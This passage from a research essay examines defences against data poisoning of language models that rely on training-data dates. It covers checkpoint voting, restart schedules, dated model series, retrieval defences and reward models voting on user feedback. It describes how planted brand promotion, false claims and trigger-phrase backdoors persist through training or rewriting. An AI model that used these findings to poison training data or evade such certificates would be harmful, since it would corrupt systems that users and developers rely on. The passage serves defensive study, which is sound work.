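times that of a single model. The guarantee would not cover poison in the shared layers, so their training data has to be older than the attack, as with RoBERTa in the headline test.

### When each model builds on the last

Instead of starting again every month, a developer can keep training the same model on new data and store a copy, called a checkpoint, at the end of each period. If $D_j$ is the data from period $j$ and $A$ is the training procedure, the checkpoints are

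$$M_j = A(M_{j-1}, D_j)$$

None of the papers on continued training discussed here covers how this affects Wang and Feizi's guarantees, but the effect follows from the definitions of earliness and duration. Suppose an attack starts in period $s$. Checkpoint $M_{s-1}$ and all earlier ones depend only on data from before the attack, so they are clean. If the attack has an earliness of at most $w$, it can affect at most the $w$ newest checkpoints. Wang and Feizi's condition for earliness therefore still holds when the latest $k$ checkpoints vote. A developer who doesn't want to run a vote can use $M_{T-w}$ alone.

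The duration guarantee fails because poison in $M_s$ carries over to $M_{s+1}$ and every later checkpoint. If a one-month attack happened two years ago, the latest 24 monthly checkpoints all descend from a poisoned model. In terms of temporal aggregation, the base coverage $n$ is the whole history of the data, which is too long for any duration certificate.

Restarting from scratch every $R$ periods, without reusing anything from before the restart, brings the duration guarantee back. Poison then can't pass from one chain of checkpoints to the next. In the worst case, an attack lasting $w$ periods ends in the first period of a new chain, and it affects

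$$w + R - 1$$

checkpoints. This is the same number as for temporal aggregation with $n = R$. With 24 monthly checkpoints and a restart every six months, a unanimous vote could certify a duration of up to seven months. The drawback is that the first checkpoint after each restart has learned from only one month of data.

The effect of poison may fade as training continues. Graf and colleagues planted comments favouring one brand in 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, and a model with 1.3 billion parameters then preferred that brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After fine-tuning on clean data, the difference was 2.6 points. Even this smaller effect matters for a certificate, which has to rule out any change to the answer.

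### How well does continued training work?

Continued training can save a lot of computation. Li and colleagues started with a 3-billion-parameter model trained on web text from May 2013 and updated it with each of the next 113 monthly parts of their dataset. The updated model used 440 billion tokens in total and nearly matched a series of seven models of the same size, trained from scratch about every two years. Those seven used 1.16 trillion tokens, or 2.6 times as much computation.

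This result depended on replay, mixing older data into each update so that the model doesn't forget it. In one version, half the tokens in each monthly update are new and the other half come equally from all the earlier months. Replay doesn't affect the guarantee about earliness, because it never puts new data into an old checkpoint. But poison from one month returns in every later update until somebody finds it and removes it from the archive.

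A larger experiment suggests that training in date order need not make the final model worse. Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, trained a model with 6 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion tokens of web text, year by year from 2018 to 2025, and saved eight yearly checkpoints. They compared it with a model of the same design trained on the same number of tokens in random order. The date-ordered model was behind for much of training but scored about the same on general tests at the end. The comparison isn't perfect because the shuffled data covered only 2020 to 2024.

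The eight checkpoints also took much less training than eight separate models would have. Training a new model from scratch each year on all the data up to that point would take about 11 trillion tokens. Fabre and colleagues finished each checkpoint with up to 126 billion tokens of training at a falling learning rate, and even if all of those tokens were extra, the total was about 3.5 trillion.

The date-ordered model was more accurate on questions about recent years and less accurate on questions about earlier ones. Each checkpoint did best on questions about the year just before its data ended, while the shuffled model did little better than chance on questions about 2024. Training in date order helps keep a model current, but if the newest data has the most influence on its output, the newest checkpoint could be more vulnerable to recent poison than a shuffled model. Fabre and colleagues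 did not test this.

Other dated models lag further behind ordinary ones. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens in date order and saved a checkpoint for each year from 2013 to 2024. The 2024 checkpoint averaged 58.1% on seven tests of reasoning and comprehension, compared with 69.2% for Google's similarly sized Gemma-3-4B. Kelly and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to scale, not to the use of dates. Fabre and colleagues' result supports this explanation, because they found no such gap between a dated model and an ordinary one that had the same design and saw the same amount of text.

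The longest series, from *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025), has a checkpoint for every year from 1999 to 2024 for each of two models. ChronoGPT generates text, and ChronoBERT turns text into features. ChronoBERT could improve the headline test, where RoBERTa's training data included news from after the headlines that the classifiers were supposed to label. A classifier trained on headlines from 2014 could use the 2013 ChronoBERT checkpoint instead of RoBERTa.

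### Adding new information to an old model

A developer who uses last year's checkpoint can let it search for newer documents, as many chatbots already do. This keeps poison from the past year out of the model's parameters, but the documents it retrieves may be malicious. Xiang and colleagues' method divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers. On one set of questions about current events, the method answered 71% correctly without an attack, and the researchers could certify that it would answer at least 38% correctly under attack. Their tests mostly allowed one malicious passage among ten.

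That guarantee assumes a limit on the number of malicious passages, so it brings back the problem of justifying a budget. Xiang and colleagues chose not to rely on timestamps because attackers can manipulate them. This is reasonable for dates that websites report themselves, but a search company could use the date its own crawler first saved each passage.

The search model that finds documents for the language model needs a date as well. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026) makes this point about financial research, where a search model trained on later data can leak information about events after the language model's training data ends. In security, a poisoned search model could keep choosing the documents that an attacker wants the language model to read.

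### When a newer model rewrites or selects old text

Developers increasingly train on synthetic data, which is text that other models have written or rephrased, such as the rephrased pages in Nemotron-CC. The safe birth date for such text is the day the model produced it.

However, the poison may be older than that date. If an attack on the rewriting model ended in 2024, text the model produced in June 2026 can still carry its effects. A certificate for duration would then have to cover the whole time from the attack until the last synthetic text entered the dataset.

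Rewriting removes some kinds of poison. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, it destroyed nearly all the gibberish but left about two thirds of the false claims. They also tested text meant to teach a model to answer harmful requests after a trigger phrase. The harmful answer survived in 70% of cases, but the trigger survived in only 7%. Rewriting may therefore stop many backdoors. But the false claims that survive have new wording and a new date, and are harder to match with the page they came from.

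The DatedGPT models are an example of how a newer model can affect data that seems old. To teach the 2013 model to follow instructions, Yan and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from 2026, turn web pages from 2013 into questions and answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro could use only words from the source page and a fixed list of connecting words, which largely keeps out later facts. This restriction wouldn't stop a poisoned model from leaving words out, such as by turning "critics deny that the product is safe" into "the product is safe". A defence against poisoning should therefore treat these questions and answers as data from 2026.

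Quality filters carry a similar risk. He et al. selected the text for their 1999 models with a classifier published in 2024, so poison in that classifier could have influenced which documents from the 1990s the models were trained on. Li et al. avoided this risk by not using a quality filter.

A developer could avoid both problems by having a model from 2014 rewrite and select the text from 2014. Today's dated models are probably too weak to do this well. After fine-tuning, Kelly and colleagues' 2024 checkpoint averaged 31% on a test of following simple instructions about length, format and required words.

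### Using dates to look for poison

The dated models described above were built for purposes other than defending against poisoning. Faro and colleagues and Fabre and colleagues wanted models to get time-sensitive facts right, and Li and colleagues wanted to update models with less computation. The models from Yan, Kelly, He and their colleagues are for testing financial forecasts, where a model trained on text from after the forecast date would look better at prediction than it is.

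Graf and colleagues suggest using dates against poisoning, though they have not built the system. A developer would compare copies of the same page from different crawls and treat the page as riskier if new comments had appeared. This would help find poison but wouldn't guarantee that none got through. It also needs an earlier copy, so it wouldn't work on a page the crawler had never visited.

### User feedback

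In language models, temporal aggregation may be most useful for training on ratings from a chatbot's users. Strangers supply these ratings, but the developer's own servers date them reliably. Training on them also takes less compute than pretraining. Ghitu and Wicker could fine-tune and deploy their 500 small models in less than two hours on one graphics processor.

Feedback also avoids much of the difficulty with text. Developers often use it to train a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. That is a choice between two labels, so Wang and Feizi's method applies unchanged. A developer could train one reward model on each month's ratings and let the latest 24 vote on every pair of answers. If all 24 agreed, the result would be certified against an attack that began up to twelve months ago.

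The developer could then use the winning answers to train the chatbot. Suppose the vote labels 100,000 pairs of answers, and 97,000 of the labels have a certificate for six months. An attacker who started within the last six months can have changed at most the other 3,000 labels. This would give the developer a justified limit on the number of poisoned samples, which partition-and-vote defences usually lack. The limit holds only if the attacker had no influence over which 100,000 pairs were chosen, so the questions and answers must also come from before the attack. The developer also can't drop the 3,000 uncertified pairs, because the attacker may have influenced which pairs those are.

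A poisoned chatbot changes which answers honest users see and rate, so the feedback problem described earlier makes a guarantee about duration less secure than one about earliness.

Rare subjects could also be a problem. If only a few people a month ask about a particular medicine, each monthly reward model will have learned little about it, and the vote may be too close to certify anything. Training each model on more months of data would help, but it would shorten the duration certificate.
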